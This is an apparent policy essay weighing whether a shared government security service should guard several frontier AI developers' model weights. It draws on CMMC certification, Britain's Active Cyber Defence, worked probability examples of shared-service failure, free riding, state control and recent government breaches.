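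About a thousand organisations were working with the NSA's centre by 2024. The defence department expects its own security rules to cover about 221,000 companies, so the centre had reached less than 0.5% of them, even though its service was free. An agency could approach each AI developer in person because there are so few, but a single refusal would matter more.

The security rules belong to a programme called Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). It has three levels.

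| CMMC level | What a company must do | Companies (department's estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Meet 15 basic requirements and certify itself | About 139,000 |
| 2 | Meet 110 requirements, in most cases with an outside assessor | About 81,000 |
| 3 | Meet 24 further requirements, checked by the government | About 1,500 |

The department estimated that a level 2 assessment would cost a little over $100,000 for three years. At level 3, a large company would also spend about $21 million on new systems and $4 million a year to run them. A frontier developer could easily afford that. The rules exist because contractors used to certify themselves, and a 2019 audit by the department's inspector general found that they did not consistently follow the requirements. AI companies that promise to police themselves might be no more consistent.

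CMMC shows how slowly a government security standard can take effect. The department published the first version in January 2020 but did not begin putting CMMC requirements into contracts until November 2025. At that time, around a hundred approved firms were available to assess some 77,000 companies. If each company needs an assessment every three years, each firm would have to complete about one every working day. A dozen AI developers would not overload the assessors, but if a standard for them also took six years, the models it was meant to protect would be long out of date.

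A government can provide some protection cheaply for everyone, as Britain's NCSC has done through the Active Cyber Defence programme it started in 2016. The centre asks hosting companies to take down fraudulent websites, filters malicious addresses for public bodies, and helps those bodies stop criminals from forging their email. The median life of a site imitating the British government fell from 42 hours to 10. Between June 2016 and November 2017, Britain's share of the world's phishing sites (fake pages that collect passwords) fell from just over 5% to just over 3%. Some of those sites may simply have moved to other countries, which would fit Powell's theory.

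The NCSC has since withdrawn some of these services, such as its email checker, because companies now sell equivalents. That suggests a useful division of labour, with governments providing what companies don't sell. A rich AI developer gains little from a free address filter that it could buy, and much more from classified warnings or background investigations.

None of these schemes is designed to stop a top-priority operation by a leading state. The cleared contractors who build secret weapons do face such operations, and they work under government vetting, inspection and counterintelligence. There are about 10,000 of them, far more than Hadshar's two to five. Their record is mixed. In 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that intruders had copied several terabytes of data about the F-35 fighter, as much data as the weights of a few large models. Officials said the most sensitive information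 was on computers without an internet connection, so the intruders apparently did not reach the most strictly protected part of the programme.

Rivals can also share defences without waiting for a government. In May 2026 AT&T, Verizon, T-Mobile and five other American communications companies founded a centre to exchange warnings, with their security chiefs on its board, according to ExecutiveBiz's *AT&T, Seven Others Establish C2 ISAC Cyber Group* (2026). That was about a year and a half after the White House disclosed that Chinese hackers had got into at least nine telecommunications companies. AI developers took a step towards a similar arrangement in 2025, when the Frontier Model Forum's members agreed to share information about threats to their models.

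### A worked example

Suppose a shared service cuts the risk at each of five developers from 5% to 1%, but has a 5% chance a year of being broken into itself, in which case the thief gets all five models. The chance of at least one theft is

1 − 0.95 × 0.99^5 = 9.7%

That is less than half of the 22.6% without the service. The benefit disappears if the service's own risk rises from 5% to about 19%, and above that the developers are safer without it.

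The service also needs more than one customer to reduce risk. It would raise a single developer's risk from 5% to 6%, but it would lower the combined risk for two developers from 9.8% to 6.9%. A shared service therefore helps when there are many holders, and a merged project would gain little from one that was no safer than itself.

How much the service can access matters as much as how often it fails. A service that tests defences, sends warnings and vets staff does not need keys to the weights. If it fails, the developers may just return to the 5% risk they had before.

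| Arrangement | At least one model stolen | All models stolen |
|---|---|---|
| Five developers, no shared service | 22.6% | About 3 in 10 million |
| Shared service that can reach the weights | 9.7% | 5% |
| Shared service that cannot reach the weights | 5.8% | About 2 in 100 million |
| One merged developer | 5% | 5% |

The third arrangement protects against theft almost as well as the merged developer, and far better against sabotage, since four models would survive the loss of one. It assumes that a service without access can protect as well as one with access. That is doubtful against the strongest attackers, because defenders who cannot see inside a network are unlikely to find an intruder who has been there for a year.

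### A common point of failure

The 5% chance of failure is invented, but shared services do fail. In November 2026, attackers broke into the cloud service that GL.iNet, a maker of travel routers, uses to manage its customers' devices, and installed malware on some of them. Hackaday (2026) concluded that when one central system can alter all customers' devices, an attacker who breaks into it can reach every one of them. In a similar case, attackers got into LiteLLM through the security scanner Trivy.

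A service can also fail by accident. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In November 2026 the NSA's internal classified network was down for days, though officials did not blame an attacker (Volz, Pager and Barnes, in *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information*). If developers needed a government system to unlock their weights every morning, such an outage would lock them all out at once.

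One partial answer is to use different services for different tasks, so that the agency that vets staff does not also run the data centres, though this gives up some of the savings from sharing.

### Less effort by each firm

Varian's work on free riding suggests that developers with a capable protector may do less to protect themselves. In the example, the service removes four fifths of each developer's risk. If developers relaxed their own defences until their risk without the service was 15% instead of 5%, the chance of at least one theft would be 18.4%. At 20%, nearly all the benefit would be gone, so the service would do net harm only if that risk rose to more than about four times its original level.

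That leaves a fair margin, which a government can protect by attaching conditions to its help. For example, an agency could refuse to share classified warnings with a developer that lets staff keep weights on laptops. Similarly, a contractor without the required CMMC certificate cannot win the contract. This threat is weaker when the government wants to protect a developer more than the developer wants protection, since cutting off a careless company would make its model easier to steal.

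### State control

An agency that protects a developer's weights may also be able to copy them, watch how the developer uses them or switch them off. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* points out that Executive Order 14409 rules out licences or permits for AI models. The voluntary framework that followed has still alarmed people on several sides. The administration does not plan to publish it, and the NSA director decides which models it covers. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "de facto licensing regime", and the Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to do the job in public.

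Nolan also mentions a report that a company's own employees would have limited access to a model while officials reviewed it. That is a sensible safeguard against insider theft, but it also lets the government keep a company from using its own product for 30 days.

This objection matters most to people who prefer several developers because they fear concentrated power. If one agency holds the keys to five companies' models, whoever controls the agency has nearly the same power as the head of a merged project. A service that only tests, warns and vets would give the state much less power, as would a rule like Forethought's that several parties must agree before anyone can decrypt the weights. Those parties could be courts or rival agencies instead of countries.

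### Small and foreign developers

Nolan's source said that only a handful of companies were present when officials explained the framework. Smaller developers worry that customers will prefer officially endorsed models. The framework reportedly covers only closed models. That makes sense for preventing theft, since the weights of open models are already public, but the framework may also exclude small companies with closed models.

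A shared security service loses most of its benefit if it leaves out a developer with weak security. In the earlier group, with four developers at 5% risk and one at 40%, the chance of at least one theft is 51%. If the service covered only the four strong developers and cut each one's risk to 1%, that chance would fall to 45%. Covering only the weak developer and cutting its risk to 1% would lower the chance to 23%. Both results include the same 5% chance that the service itself fails. A government with room for one more customer should therefore take the one with the worst security, as long as its model is near the frontier.

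Foreign developers are harder to include. An American agency would hesitate to share classified warnings with the French developer Mistral, which might not want the NSA testing its network. Britain is an easier partner because it already exchanges intelligence with the United States through the Five Eyes alliance of English-speaking countries. Nobody has proposed that the United States help guard Alibaba's or ByteDance's weights, although criminals who stole them could use the models anywhere.

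### Governments' own breaches

The shared body would itself have to be hard to break into, and American intelligence agencies have been breached. In November 2026, the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence discovered an intrusion into a system for analysing public information. It reportedly also affected the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which studies satellite images. WSOC-TV's *Hackers breach CIA’s unclassified computer system* (2026) relays a report that officials suspected the intruders had used Artex, an AI hacking tool that a Chinese engineer had released. Early signs pointed to China, according to IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Exposes System Used by US Spies To Track Social Media*, but no official has publicly blamed anyone.

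In the same month, the FBI was investigating an apparent hack of its national crime database. Intruders reached the system the Agriculture Department uses to pay farmers, and the Treasury's financial crimes office found unauthorised access to some of its systems. Hackaday mentions a minor intrusion at the military's own Cyber Defense Command. Officials said the airline and bank outages around then were unrelated and were not attacks (IBTimes UK's *CIA and US Spy Chiefs Hit by Data Breach*).

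These cases are weaker evidence against a government service than they look. All the intelligence systems involved were unclassified and needed an internet connection to work, and no one has reported a breach of a classified network. The government also runs thousands of systems, so several break-ins in a month do not establish whether a particular system's risk is above or below 19% a year.

A 2025 breach is a closer parallel to a shared service. Hackers broke into an unclassified website that the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, uses to handle contracts with private companies. According to SC Media's *US intelligence site breached*, they accessed suppliers' intellectual property and personal details. The companies had to give the government this information to work with it. Developers that sent audit reports, staff lists or network plans to a protecting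 agency would be in the same position. The 2015 theft of personnel records shows how much a central vetting office can lose.

Such material is safest on a classified network. But developers' staff would then need clearances to use the service, and Thiergart thinks clearances already take too long to get.
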